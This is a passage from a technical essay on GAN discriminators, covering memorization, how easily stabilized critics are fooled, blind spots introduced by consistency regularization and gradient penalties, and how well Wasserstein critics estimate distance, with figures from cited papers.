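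Adaptive discriminator augmentation, the method that did help, changes the data, not the loss. It randomly flips, rotates, shifts and recolours both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator, which therefore rarely receives an unaltered image. Training applies more of these changes when r_t rises above its target. With 10,000 training images, this cut the distance from 30.73 to 8.29. With 140,000, the results were slightly worse than without augmentation, as expected if there was little memorization left to prevent. Augmentations that are too strong can also leak into the generator's outputs.

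It is debatable whether the overfitted runs count as stable. They were repeatable and did not oscillate, but the discriminator's scores kept moving apart. So they show that a discriminator can memorize while a stabilizer is working. BigGAN's runs with a strong R1 penalty came closer to settling, but the evidence about their discriminators is a single phrase.

### Why held-out accuracy was near 50 percent

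Every image in BigGAN's held-out test was real. A discriminator that accepted only its training images would have classified almost none of them as real, so a result near 50 percent needs explaining. When this question came up in *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant replied that random guessing would give 50 percent. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a network that has memorized its training data would perform at chance on new images.

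The person who had asked then reasoned that the discriminator should accept nearly all held-out images if it relied on features that all photographs share, and hardly any if it relied on features that only the training images have. Accepting half suggests that its features have little to do with what held-out photographs look like. On this reading, the discriminator "acts nonsensically" on anything unlike its training images.

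But the comparison with a coin leaves out the generated images. A coin would accept half of those too, while BigGAN's discriminators probably accepted very few, because their loss could only approach zero if they scored both real and generated images correctly. Brock and colleagues don't give the figure, but suppose the discriminator accepted 4 percent of generated images and 52 percent of held-out photographs. A held-out photograph would then be 13 times as likely to pass as a generated image. Using acceptance rates instead of mean scores in the formula for r_v gives (98 − 52) / (98 − 4), or 0.49. By that measure, the discriminator would be about halfway between generalizing and memorizing.

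A discriminator that passes held-out photographs may have learned only the typical flaws of its current generator, which those photographs don't have. Random static also lacks these flaws and might pass just as often. Scoring static, drawings and badly damaged photographs would take almost no effort and would help show whether the discriminator has learned what photographs look like or only what its generator gets wrong. The difference matters a great deal if the discriminator is used as a reward, because one that detects only one generator's flaws offers no protection against a new generator with different ones.

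### The stable runs on 292 million images

Brock and colleagues also trained BigGANs on 292 million images from JFT-300M, a dataset of labelled photographs much larger than ImageNet. These runs stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of steps without the heavy constraints that ImageNet had required. Making the networks a third wider than the main ImageNet models also improved the images, which it had not done on ImageNet.

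More data should make memorization much harder. A participant in the LessWrong discussion estimated that even 500,000 steps, with 2,048 images in each, would be only about 3.4 passes through JFT-300M. On ImageNet, the same batch size gives about 260 passes before the typical collapse at 165,000 steps. The BigGAN paper reports no test of whether the JFT-300M discriminators scored held-out photographs much like training ones, as one might expect after so few passes, and the same participant guessed that nobody had run one.

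Testing the discriminators trained on the larger dataset on held-out images would have been very informative. R1 stabilized training on ImageNet, and so did using a larger dataset, but the two could have produced quite different discriminators even with equally stable loss curves. If the discriminators trained on the larger dataset did generalize, we could learn more about a critic from why its training was stable than from the fact that it was stable. If they didn't, memorization would not explain the poor held-out scores on ImageNet, since discriminators trained on the larger dataset saw each image only three or four times, which is hardly enough to memorize it.

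### Does a memorizing discriminator do any harm?

Brock and colleagues defend their discriminator by arguing that it only has to guide the generator, but a discriminator that memorizes may teach the generator to copy. To check for copying, they found the training images closest to their generated ones, comparing both pixels and the features that two image classifiers extract. The closest matches were visibly different from the generated images. Their generator also moved smoothly between very dissimilar images, which would be hard for a model that had only stored examples.

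Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* that pictures of nearest neighbours are weak evidence about whether a generator has memorized its training images, and they used a stricter test. They searched for the input that made the generator reproduce a given real image as closely as possible, then compared the remaining errors for training and validation images. A generator that had memorized its training images should reproduce them more closely than validation images. By this test, ordinary GANs appeared to generalize well, but models that combined the adversarial loss with other losses did not. This supports the claim that a generator can avoid copying even if its discriminator memorizes.

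Good quality scores would not have settled the matter, because the usual ones reward copying. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* compares a GAN with a model that only returns its training images, using two measures for which lower is better. On held-out images, the copies had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 5.63 and the GAN 38.6. A measure based on a neural-network critic favoured the GAN on held-out images, with 12.9 against 14.7 for the copies, but overwhelmingly favoured the copies on the training images. So a critic can detect memorization in a generator well, provided that the comparison uses data that neither of them has seen.

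Copying is the extreme case of depending on particular training images. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) describes statistical tests that distinguish copying from this broader dependence, and applies them to generative models trained on different amounts of CIFAR-10. The models trained on 100 or 200 images stored their training sets. With 500 images, a fifth of the outputs were copies, and with 1,000 the copying stopped. But some overfitted models that copied nothing still depended detectably on their training images. A generator that passes a copying test may therefore still depend too much on the particular images it was trained on.

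A participant in the LessWrong discussion offered an admittedly speculative explanation of how a discriminator that memorizes can train a generator that doesn't copy. They suggested that the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each training image, and that the generator's outputs repeatedly move toward these regions and are pushed out again as the discriminator updates. Because neural networks tend to learn simple functions, the generator ends up covering the space between the examples as well. The distance-based critic from the 1,000-digit example is partly consistent with this explanation. From any starting image, its gradient points toward the nearest training image, so it encourages copying. Any variety in the generator's output must then come from the generator's own smoothness and from the continual changes in the discriminator.

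So memorization can be defended for ImageNet, where the generated images were the best of their time, but not for small sets of faces, where the same kind of discriminator stopped giving useful guidance and the images got worse. The defence also holds only while the discriminator keeps training, since BigGAN's generator collapsed immediately once the discriminator was frozen.

Memorization is much harder to defend if the discriminator will be kept for use after training. An r_v of 0.85 means that an excellent new output scores nearly as badly as an average fake. If such a critic supplied a robot's reward, the policy would get more reward by reproducing the recorded demonstrations than by doing the task equally well in a different way. There is little direct evidence of how well discriminators rank quality. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant reported informally that sorting images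 by a discriminator's score gave odd results. A programming mistake was part of the problem. Others who corrected it found the ranking much better, but it still did not match realism very well.

### Discriminator overfitting since 2025

Researchers still treat overfitting as an open problem. In *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) list it among the problems that small datasets add to the older ones of mode collapse and poor convergence. They define an overfitted network as one that can only reproduce its training samples. This definition describes a generator, but a discriminator can memorize the training data long before its generator reaches that stage.

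Much of the newer work concerns distillation, in which a fast image generator learns to match a slower one, usually a diffusion model that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. A discriminator often helps to train the fast generator. In *SD3.5-Flash* (2025), the discriminator consists of small networks on top of another network's features. The developers periodically reset these small networks to random weights to reduce overfitting, a technique they took from an earlier system. They did this even though they could produce any number of "real" examples, which were images from the slower model. Resetting erases everything the discriminator has learned, including what it has memorized. That is reasonable for a discriminator that nobody intends to keep, but it would make no sense for one that is meant to become a lasting reward.

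Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs is a gentler remedy. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) examines how much noise works best when distilling a diffusion model into a single-step generator. With very little noise, real and generated images hardly overlap, so the discriminator can tell them apart by trivial artifacts or by memorizing particular real samples, and the generator collapses onto a few kinds of image. With heavy noise, real and generated images both look like static, and the discriminator has nothing to learn from. Training only at the higher noise levels gave a poor Fréchet Inception Distance of 9.98. Moderately low noise gave the best results because it obscures the training images just enough to keep the discriminator from recognizing individual ones.

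*ZeroDiff++* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same remedy. The paper is about recognizing categories that have no training images, and it trains a discriminator on noised data. If a critic has Lipschitz constant L, its average scores on two sets of images differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between the sets. Diffusion multiplies each image by √a, where a is between 0 and 1, and then adds random noise. If we add the same noise to a training image and a held-out image, the distance between them also shrinks by a factor of √a. At a = 0.25, the maximum possible gap between average training and held-out scores is therefore half as large. This assumes that the discriminators trained with and without noise have similar capacities and Lipschitz constants.

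This reasoning also suggests why Lipschitz limits had so little effect in the earlier experiments. Two photographs usually differ in thousands of pixels, so even a large training set is far from most held-out images. The Lipschitz bound grows with that distance, so it allows a large gap between the critic's scores on training and held-out images. The distance-based critic produces much of the gap that the bound allows, since its average gap equals the average distance from a held-out image to the nearest training image.

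The theorem in *ZeroDiff++* limits how large the gap can be but does not show that a trained discriminator's gap gets smaller. Noise also shrinks the distance between real and generated images by the same factor. If both gaps in the formula for r_v were halved, r_v would stay at 0.85, and the discriminator would still score held-out images almost like fakes.

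## How easily can a stabilized discriminator be fooled?

Both an attacker and a generator that follows the discriminator's gradient search for inputs that the discriminator gets wrong. Limiting how steeply the score can change gives some protection against this search, but only when the changes to the input are small.

### What a slope limit guarantees

Suppose a discriminator accepts an image as real if its score is above some threshold, and a generated image scores m below it. This shortfall is the margin. If the discriminator has a Lipschitz constant of K, moving the image by a distance r changes its score by at most K·r. To lift the image over the threshold, an attacker therefore has to move it by at least

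r = m / K

This guarantee holds against every possible attack, but how useful it is depends on the size of r.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. With m = 0.5 and K = 1, the protected distance is 0.5. An attack that changes all the numbers equally stays within this distance if it changes each by no more than 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels per colour, so 0.009 is just over two levels. Brightening the whole picture by three levels, which hardly anyone would notice, exceeds the protected distance. The discriminator might still reject the brighter picture, since its score may change more slowly than K allows, but the slope limit no longer guarantees it.

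A discriminator with a lower K is not necessarily harder to fool. If we halve all the scores, K falls to 0.5 and the margin to 0.25, so r is still 0.5 and the same images fool the discriminator. Brock and colleagues similarly point out that an unconstrained network could satisfy a larger margin in their loss just by learning to produce larger outputs, and that spectral normalization makes the choice of margin meaningful by preventing this.

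Successful co-training tends to shrink the margin because the scores of real and generated images converge. This is fine for generated images that are as good as the real ones, but a worthless image that happens to get the same score also passes without alteration.

When the score serves as a reward, the generator gains from any increase, with no threshold to cross. The slope limit then only reduces the reward from small exploits.

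### Attacks that take three or four steps

In *Direct Adversarial Training*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) measured how many steps an attack needs to fool a discriminator. They trained a DCGAN on MNIST digits and took generated digits from before the generator had converged. At each step, the attack used the discriminator's gradient to change the pixels slightly and bring a digit's score closer to that of a real digit. The attack counted as successful once the two scores were within 0.02, which took 3.2 steps on average. The opposite attack, which gave real digits the score of generated ones, took 3.88 steps. Li and colleagues could not tell the altered digits from the originals by eye.

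So an unfinished digit could get a real digit's score without becoming a better digit. However, this discriminator had no limit on its slope, or Lipschitz constant. It used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network and often helps training but does not impose such a limit. The experiment shows how fragile an ordinary discriminator is, but not how one with a gradient penalty or spectral normalization would have done.

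The paper's proposed defence, DAT, applies a one-step attack to every image during training. It shifts each real image so that its score moves towards the average for generated images, and shifts each generated image the other way. The discriminator then trains on the shifted images with their original labels. With this defence, the attack needed 37.36 steps for generated digits and 7.44 for real ones. The paper's text describes the number of steps as "significantly reduced", but the figures in the caption show an increase. The caption is almost certainly right, because an effective defence would make the attack take longer.

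With a fixed step size, the number of steps is roughly proportional to the gap in score divided by the slope, so it roughly measures m/K. By this measure, DAT made it almost 12 times as hard to raise a generated digit's score, which is what matters for a reward, but less than twice as hard to lower a real digit's. Still, 37 steps is a very short search compared with the thousands of updates in an ordinary training run.

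The paper also reports how many images generated on CIFAR-10 had a nearby image that could fool the discriminator. DAT greatly reduced their share, which stayed low across different GAN models. Li and colleagues also provide indirect evidence about spectral normalization, because they added DAT to three models built on the architecture of SNGAN, the GAN for which Miyato and colleagues devised the technique. The Fréchet Inception Distance on CIFAR-10 fell from 19.75 to 17.93 for SNGAN itself and from 16.75 to 15.34 for SSGAN, but barely changed for InfoMaxGAN (17.71 to 17.69). So in two of the three cases, attacking the discriminator during training gave a benefit that the existing set-up had not. These scores measure the generated images and don't show how many steps it would take to fool those discriminators.

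DAT also limits the discriminator's slope less than it first appears to. Li and colleagues show that, for small shifts, it acts like a gradient penalty on images that the discriminator scores on the correct side of the other class's average. On images that it scores on the wrong side, the sign flips, and training rewards a steeper slope. This is meant to help the discriminator correct its mistakes quickly, and may well do so during training. But a discriminator frozen before the correction was complete could be most sensitive where its scores were wrong.

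### Can a generator find these inputs by itself?

An attacker can change each pixel freely, whereas a generator can only change its parameters. Li and colleagues argue that the result can be much the same. Take a generator with one parameter p and output f(p·z), and let d be the gradient of the score with respect to that output, which is the direction an attacker would choose. By the chain rule, a gradient step changes p in proportion to f′·z·d, where f′ is the slope of f. This in turn changes the output by

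f′·z × (f′·z·d) = (f′·z)² · d

The square is never negative, so the output either moves in the attacker's direction or doesn't change. Li and colleagues extend the argument to generators with more layers, but they describe their proof as "not strict" and use it only to show that a generator may produce adversarial inputs.

In a generator with many parameters and pixels, a matrix replaces the square. A small update still raises the score, but it leaves out any part of the attacker's change that the generator cannot produce. For example, a generator that can only draw smooth strokes cannot add noise to single pixels. In one step, a generator can therefore do less than an attack that changes pixels directly. Over many steps it may be able to do more, because most attacks stay close to the original image and a generator does not have to.

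In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) expect the same weakness to prolong training. They argue that a discriminator can learn to recognize some adversarial patterns, but the generator easily finds others, so the game never ends. If they are right, a co-trained discriminator may always have adversarial inputs somewhere, and it is protected because it corrects them about as fast as the generator finds them.

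### Sensitivity that settles only on the training images

Adversarial training also commonly means training a network on attacked inputs, which should make it hard to fool. Liu and Hsieh tested how well this robustness carries over to new images. They trained VGG16, an image classifier rather than a GAN discriminator, on CIFAR-10 photographs in which an attack had changed each value by up to 8/256. Changing every value by 8/256 moves the image a distance of 1.73, more than three times the distance protected in the example above.

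During training, Liu and Hsieh measured the classifier's local sensitivity, which is the size of the gradient of its loss with respect to the image. The sensitivity settled at a low level on training images but kept growing on test images. The classifier's accuracy under attack also differed widely between the two sets. With attacks stronger than about 0.03 per value, which is almost exactly the strength used in training, accuracy dropped to zero even on the training images.

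The sensitivity measure can mislead because a classifier's loss is nearly flat wherever its answer is correct and confident, however steep its output is. Some of the growth in sensitivity on test images could therefore come from confident mistakes rather than steeper outputs. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, and they also show that adversarial inputs are much easier to find near test images than near training images.

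To explain the gap, Liu and Hsieh approximate adversarial training by a penalty on the loss's slope at each training image, which closely resembles R1. If a discriminator with R1 behaved like their classifier, the penalty would settle at a low value while the slope at new images kept growing, so monitoring the penalty would not reveal the growth. I know of no direct evidence that this happens in GANs, but it would fit with the poor held-out scores of BigGAN's discriminators under every form of regularization. Spectral normalization should be less vulnerable because it limits the slope at new images too.

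Liu and Hsieh thought the cause was a shortage of data, so they used a generator to give the classifier extra training images. With a different network, ResNet18, this raised accuracy under a strong attack from 29.6 to 36.4 percent. The classifier still misclassified nearly two thirds of the attacked images, even though it had been trained to resist such attacks.

### Freezing BigGAN's discriminator

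The experiments so far made small changes to images. Brock and colleagues ran one without this limit. They took a BigGAN checkpoint saved before the model collapsed, froze the discriminator, and continued training the generator. The generator collapsed immediately and raised the discriminator's loss above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3. When they froze the generator instead, the discriminator remained stable, and its loss on both real and generated images slowly approached zero.

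BigGAN uses the hinge loss, which in its usual form assigns a loss of max(0, 1 + s) to a generated image with score s. The frozen discriminator's loss on real images could not have changed much, so nearly all of the increase in loss must have come from generated images. Their average score must have reached almost 300, compared with at most 2 when the loss is normal.

The paper gives no quality measurements for this experiment, but elsewhere it describes collapse as a fall in sample quality from its peak to its lowest value within a few hundred steps. If collapse means the same thing here, the score rose by hundreds of points while the images got much worse. By the definition used from the start, ordinary generator updates were enough to exploit this discriminator.

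Both networks had spectral normalization, but this did not prevent the score from rising by about 300 points. If the Lipschitz constant was exactly 1, the image had to move a distance of at least about 300 to gain that much. BigGAN's images at 128 by 128 pixels consist of 49,152 numbers between −1 and 1, so two images can be up to 443 apart. A distance of 300 is therefore possible, but the typical number would have to move about two thirds of the way across its range. More likely, the constant was above 1, because the usual guarantee applies to layers stacked in a simple chain. BigGAN's discriminator also has connections that add a block's input to its output, and a final stage that sums features over the whole image, and both can raise the constant.

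Changes in the learning rates had similar effects. These experiments started from checkpoints saved 10,000 or 20,000 steps before a collapse:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise either network's learning rate, or both | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the discriminator's rate only | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the generator's rate only | Collapse delayed, sometimes by over 100,000 steps, but the images stopped improving or slowly got worse |
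| More discriminator steps per generator step | No effect, or a delayed collapse with the same cost |

Freezing the discriminator is the extreme case of lowering its learning rate. Brock and colleagues suggest that a slower discriminator can no longer "keep up" with the generator, which fits both results. This explanation also suggests that the normal loss of 0 to 3 depended on the discriminator's continual updates. If so, a low loss during co-training is poor evidence of how the same discriminator would perform once those updates stop.

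The loss probably fluctuated least in the run with the frozen generator, since the discriminator only had to separate two fixed sources of images. A discriminator can do that by memorizing the training photographs, or by finding a flaw that the frozen generator never corrects.

However, these results come from runs that were going to collapse anyway. Doubling both learning rates made them collapse immediately, although a new run can normally start with those rates without becoming unstable. The networks may already have been fragile, which could have made the frozen discriminator unusually easy to exploit. Runs that R1 had fully stabilized would have been a fairer test, but Brock and colleagues report no freezing experiment on them. R1 made those discriminators smoother, so the score might have risen more slowly. But there is little reason to expect that it would have stopped rising, because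 a frozen critic in the Dirac-GAN can be exploited even when its slope is close to zero.

### The case for robust discriminators

Zhou and Krähenbühl argue that robustness to small changes can improve training, which is a much stronger case for it than the modest benefit described so far. They consider ℓ(G), the value of the GAN objective for a generator G against the best possible discriminator. If the discriminator is unconstrained, this value can be almost useless as a guide. In the Dirac-GAN, it is 0 if the generator matches the data exactly and constant everywhere else, so a generator that is slightly wrong gets no indication of which way to move.

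Now suppose that shifting every generated output by less than some distance δ changes the discriminator's loss by less than ε on average. Zhou and Krähenbühl prove that the same shift then changes ℓ by less than ε. Let L(G, D) be the objective for a given pair, let u be the shift, and let D be the best discriminator against G. The best discriminator against the shifted generator G + u does at least as well against it as D does, so

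ℓ(G) − ℓ(G + u) ≤ L(G, D) − L(G + u, D)

The right-hand side uses the same discriminator twice, so the terms for real data cancel. This leaves the average change in D's loss when the generator's outputs shift, which is less than ε by assumption. Swapping the two generators in this argument gives the bound in the other direction. The result holds for any GAN loss, whereas earlier theory attributed this smoothness only to the Wasserstein loss.

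Zhou and Krähenbühl compared two penalties with WGAN-GP's gradient penalty. Adversarial regularization penalizes changes in the discriminator's output under attack, and robust feature matching penalizes changes in its last layer of features. They also tested 55 random combinations of loss, architecture and training settings. Robust feature matching gave the best images in 37 of them, the gradient penalty in 11, added noise in 6 and no regularization in 1.

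Li and colleagues later repeated part of the comparison with the same code but got much weaker results. These are the Fréchet Inception Distances that the two papers report for CIFAR-10:

| Paper and loss | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Adversarial regularization | Robust feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Krähenbühl, standard | 34.25 | 30.22 | 24.06 | 24.50 |
| Zhou and Krähenbühl, least squares | 32.03 | 29.72 | 27.42 | 25.22 |
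| Zhou and Krähenbühl, Wasserstein | 41.58 | 26.20 | 28.42 | 24.90 |
| Li and colleagues, standard | 30.20 | 27.80 | 29.37 | 27.89 |
| Li and colleagues, least squares | 25.20 | 24.40 | 26.49 | 26.05 |
| Li and colleagues, Wasserstein | 29.43 | 26.03 | 27.26 | 26.83 |

In Li and colleagues' later comparison, the gradient penalty did better than both robust methods with all three losses, and with the least-squares loss both robust methods did worse than no penalty. Li and colleagues were promoting their own method and used different optimizer settings, while Zhou and Krähenbühl had tuned each combination separately. The robust methods' benefit may be real but depend heavily on tuning.

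Other evidence suggests that robustness helps. Liu and Hsieh found that GAN training converged three to seven times faster when they attacked the real images during training. They reason that if the discriminator's score is very steep, a tiny change in the generator's parameters is enough to turn a rejected image into an accepted one, so the generator doesn't have to make larger changes and progress is slow. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Network*, trained both networks against worst-case perturbations and improved on five GANs, including WGAN-GP and SNGAN, which already had stabilizers.

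Zhang and colleagues also prove a link between robustness and generalization. Their theorem bounds the difference between a discriminator's objective on its training sample and on all data, and the bound is tighter if the loss varies less in a small neighbourhood of each training example. But the bound also contains a term that grows with the number of regions needed to divide the data so that the loss is nearly constant within each. With 50,000 training images, that term alone exceeds the greatest possible loss once there are more than about 36,000 regions. Photographs vary so much that they may well need more regions than that, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

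### Why smooth training does not make a discriminator robust

Zhou and Krähenbühl's theorem shows that a robust discriminator gives a smooth objective, but smooth training does not guarantee that the discriminator is robust to even small changes in regions the generator never visits. In the extended Dirac-GAN, training is just as smooth with v = 1,000 as with v = 1. But with v = 1,000, a step of 0.01 at x = 6, where the generator never goes, changes the score by about 10.

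The guarantee is also limited near the generator's own outputs, because it only bounds an average. Zhou and Krähenbühl show that adding λ times their penalty to the discriminator's objective keeps the average squared change in its output, under the worst small perturbation, below a fixed number divided by λ. For the standard GAN loss, that number is 2·log 2, or about 1.39. With λ = 100, the average squared change is at most 0.0139, but one image in 10,000 could still change by almost 12 points if the others did not change at all. A search for high scores would look for exactly those images, because a change that large is enough to move the discriminator from even odds to more than 99.99 percent certainty that an image is real.

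The theorem also assumes that the penalty uses the worst perturbation, whereas the main experiments estimated it with a single gradient step. The perturbations were also tiny. For feature matching, δ was 0.05. Spread over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that total size alters each value by about 0.0009, less than a quarter of one brightness level. Zhou and Krähenbühl wanted to smooth the objective, and such small changes may be enough for that. They judged the result by image quality and did not report how well the finished discriminators withstood attack.

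Small changes also add up. Suppose a discriminator has a slope of 1 in some direction, so a step of 0.05 raises its score by 0.05. It easily passes a robustness test at that distance. But a thousand such steps raise the score by 50. They cover a distance of 50, close to the maximum of 55 between two CIFAR-10 images. No single step breaks the bound or disturbs a loss curve, and a frozen discriminator cannot lower the score along the way.

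## Can a stabilizer create a blind spot?

A stabilizer changes what the critic learns, which can introduce new errors. If training teaches a discriminator to ignore a certain kind of change, the generator can make that change without being penalized. Other stabilizers control the critic's slope only at some inputs, or leave the critic too simple to represent the data.

### Training a discriminator to ignore changes

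*Consistency Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) introduced a method that makes an altered copy of each real training image, for example by shifting or flipping it, and penalizes the discriminator for scoring the two images differently. *A Systematic Survey of Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2020) compares this penalty to a Lipschitz limit that covers only edits that preserve an image's meaning. The method therefore depends on choosing edits that preserve meaning.

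The original version altered only real images, which can make the edit itself a sign that an image is real. Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Consistency Regularization for GANs*, demonstrated this with cutout, an edit that blacks out part of an image. With the largest cutouts, 66 percent of the generated images contained black rectangles. Their solution, balanced consistency regularization (bCR), applies the penalty to generated images as well:

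λ · [D(x) − D(T(x))]² + λ · [D(G(z)) − D(T(G(z)))]²

Here T is the random edit. With λ = 10, only 1 percent of the images contained rectangles. bCR also improved BigGAN's Fréchet Inception Distance on ImageNet from 8.73 to 6.24.

However, Karras and colleagues argue that a discriminator that has learned to ignore an edit can't penalize a generator for making it. They trained a GAN on 5,000 faces, using bCR with shifts as the only edit, and averaged 10,000 of the generated faces. The average was much blurrier than that of the real faces because the generator had begun shifting its faces. When bCR used rotations of up to 45 degrees, those leaked into the generated images too. Karras and colleagues conclude that bCR has much the same effect as adding edited images to the training set, so it suits only edits that would be acceptable in the generated images. Mirroring is often acceptable, but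 turning an image upside down rarely is.

A small example shows how little penalty remains. Suppose that real faces are always centred, while the generator makes perfect faces that are always off-centre. Suppose also that T turns each kind into the other. Let d be the score of a centred face minus that of an off-centre one. With the simple difference loss in Zhao and colleagues' description of bCR, the discriminator minimizes

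−d + 2λd²

The minimum is at d = 1/(4λ), or 0.025 for λ = 10. The generator could therefore gain only 0.025 points by centring its faces. Without bCR, the discriminator would widen this gap as far as its slope limit allowed.

The results for cutouts and shifts are compatible. Under the original method, adding a black rectangle could raise an image's score. bCR removes that advantage, so training doesn't reward the generator for drawing rectangles, but it also barely penalizes off-centre faces. Zhao and colleagues suspected that other edits leak too, but noted that less visible ones are much harder to confirm.

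### When augmentation is safe

Adaptive augmentation, the remedy for overfitting on small datasets, avoids this problem because the discriminator receives only augmented images and isn't trained to score an image and its augmented copy alike. Karras and colleagues call an augmentation non-leaking if the augmented real and generated images can have the same distribution only when the originals do.

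An augmentation can be non-leaking even if individual images can't be restored. For example, one that turns 90 percent of images completely black is non-leaking, because the remaining 10 percent still show what the original images looked like. Random quarter-turns can leak. If every face image is rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability, a quarter of the faces end up in each orientation, regardless of how they were oriented before. The discriminator then can't distinguish a generator that makes upright faces from one that makes rotated faces.

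Skipping the random turn some of the time solves this. Let p be the probability of applying it, and u the share of faces that were upright to begin with. Afterwards, the upright share is

(1 − p)·u + p/4

If p is below 1, this share reveals u. Suppose that all real faces are upright and the generator makes all its faces lying on their left side. The formula for the best discriminator then gives these scores:

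| Probability of a random turn | Upright real faces after editing | Upright generated faces after editing | Score of an upright face | Score of a face on its left side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 25.75% | 24.75% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 0.99 the difference still exists, but a network trained on limited samples could easily miss it. Karras and colleagues found the same in practice. Below about 0.85, their generators always produced upright faces. Close to 1, the orientation was random, and in between it sometimes started out wrong and was partly corrected. They suggest 0.8 as a practical limit, but their adaptive method exceeded it when there were only 2,000 training images.

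Non-leaking augmentation provably keeps an edit out of the generated images, but it can still leave a discriminator that doesn't penalize that edit. Suppose p is 0.8 and the generator has correctly learned to make upright faces. After the random turns, 20 percent of both the real and the generated faces lie on their left side, so the best discriminator gives such a face a score of ½, the same as an upright one. If the generator started turning its faces, further training would lower that score, as in the first row of the table. But if someone froze the discriminator, the generator could turn every face without lowering its score.

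### Where the gradient penalties apply

Controlling the critic's slope everywhere was computationally impractical, so Gulrajani and colleagues controlled it along lines between real and generated examples. They chose those lines because the best Wasserstein critic has a slope of 1 along some of them. They wrote that enforcing the slope there "seems sufficient", and it worked well in their experiments.

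To see what this leaves out, imagine real examples at the points (0, 0) and (0, 1) on a sheet of graph paper, and generated ones at (4, 0) and (4, 1). Every line that WGAN-GP samples lies inside the rectangle with these four corners. Take the critic

c(x, y) = −x + K·max(0, y − 2)

Inside the rectangle, the critic's slope is exactly 1, so the penalty is zero. The critic gives the real points 0 and the generated points −4, and the difference of 4 is the correct Wasserstein distance because each generated point has to move 4 units. Yet K can be any number. With K = 100, the point (2, 12) gets a score of 998, although no real examples are near it.

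R1 would measure this critic's slope only at the two real points, and R2 only at the two generated ones. R1 alone leaves the slope unconstrained in the middle of the rectangle and at the generated points, where the discriminator's gradients exploded in the StackedMNIST runs.

In image space, a point on the line between two pictures is a blend, with one picture faded over the other. WGAN-GP therefore controls the critic's slope on blends of real and generated pictures, but not on pictures unlike any such blend. The area it covers can also shrink as the generator improves. Early in training, the lines run from photographs to shapeless noise, but by the end they run from photographs to near-photographs. The critic may keep a moderate slope elsewhere from earlier training, but the penalty no longer enforces it.

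The penalty can also push the critic toward the wrong slope at the points it does cover. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* points out that a slope of 1 is correct between examples paired so that moving one distribution onto the other takes the least total distance, but WGAN-GP pairs examples at random. Even with correct pairs, WGAN-GP can penalize a smooth critic for a flat spot it needs. If the real data are at 0 and the generated outputs at −1 and 1, the best critic rises to a peak at 0 and then falls, so a smooth critic has to be flat at the peak. The paper therefore recommends penalizing only slopes above 1, but this milder penalty still applies only at the sampled points.

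### What weight clipping costs

Weight clipping, the original Wasserstein GAN's way of limiting the critic's slope, has no such gaps, because small weights limit the slope at every input. But it makes the critic too simple. Gulrajani and colleagues demonstrated this on several toy distributions. They fixed the generated distribution at the real data plus random noise, trained each critic until it stopped improving, and plotted its scores across the plane.

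The clipped critics didn't capture the data's higher moments, which describe a distribution's shape in more detail than its average and spread. They learned very simple approximations of the best critic, which would have followed the arrangement of the data. Critics with a gradient penalty didn't have this problem.

Suppose, for example, that the real data are −1 and 1 in equal numbers, while the generator produces a bell curve with the same average, 0, and the same variance, 1. A simple critic of the form a + bx + cx² gives both distributions the same average score for any a, b and c, because that score depends only on the average and the variance. The critic therefore can't detect that the generator's most common outputs are near 0, where there are no real data.

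*On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* explains part of the cause. An optimal Wasserstein critic must reach its maximum slope somewhere. In the standard clipped network that the paper analyses, this is possible only if every weight is at the edge of its allowed range and all first-layer units weight the inputs identically. With two inputs, the score can then depend only on their sum or their difference, so it varies in only one diagonal direction and can't follow a ring or a spiral.

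Gulrajani and colleagues don't claim that this always happens in practice. The original Wasserstein GAN used batch normalization, which reduces the problem somewhat, and they left it out. But they found that other limits on the weights besides clipping, including weight decay, can also make a critic too simple.

### Does the critic measure the distance?

Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that a Wasserstein critic's limited size makes it hard to know how closely its scores estimate the distance between generated and real data. A perfect critic would measure this distance reliably, which would make its scores easier to trust.

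Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, compared such estimates with distances computed directly. They took two sets of 512 images from the same collection, trained a critic to separate them for 500 steps, and used an optimal-transport program to find the actual distance:

| Images | Computed distance | Gradient penalty | Weight clipping | c-transform |
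|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 12.65 | 4.21 | 2.03 | 12.64 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 24.78 | 11.10 | 4.00 | 24.77 |
| CelebA faces | 43.07 | 28.17 | 20.93 | 43.06 |

The c-transform calculates the scores for one set of images from the scores for the other set and the distances between the images. This satisfies the mathematical constraint automatically, without limiting the critic's slope. Its estimate was almost exactly right, while those of the two standard methods were far too low.

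With the gradient penalty, the estimates were too low by a factor that varied, which makes them less useful for comparing generators than if the factor were constant. The computed distance was 3.0 times the estimate for digits and 1.5 times for faces. When Mallasto and colleagues trained the critics on batches of 64 images instead of all 512, these factors rose to 8.5 and 4.3. During actual GAN training on faces, the estimates were instead too high, which the researchers attribute to critics exceeding their slope limit.

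Five hundred steps is a short run, and in a longer test neither standard method had fully converged after 15,000. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) trained WGAN-GP critics for 300,000 steps on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, whereas a critic normally gets ten steps or fewer before the generator changes. The computed distance between the sets was 41.21. Because a steeper critic gives a proportionally larger estimate, they divided each estimate by the steepest slope they measured. The results were still about ten times too small across a range of settings.

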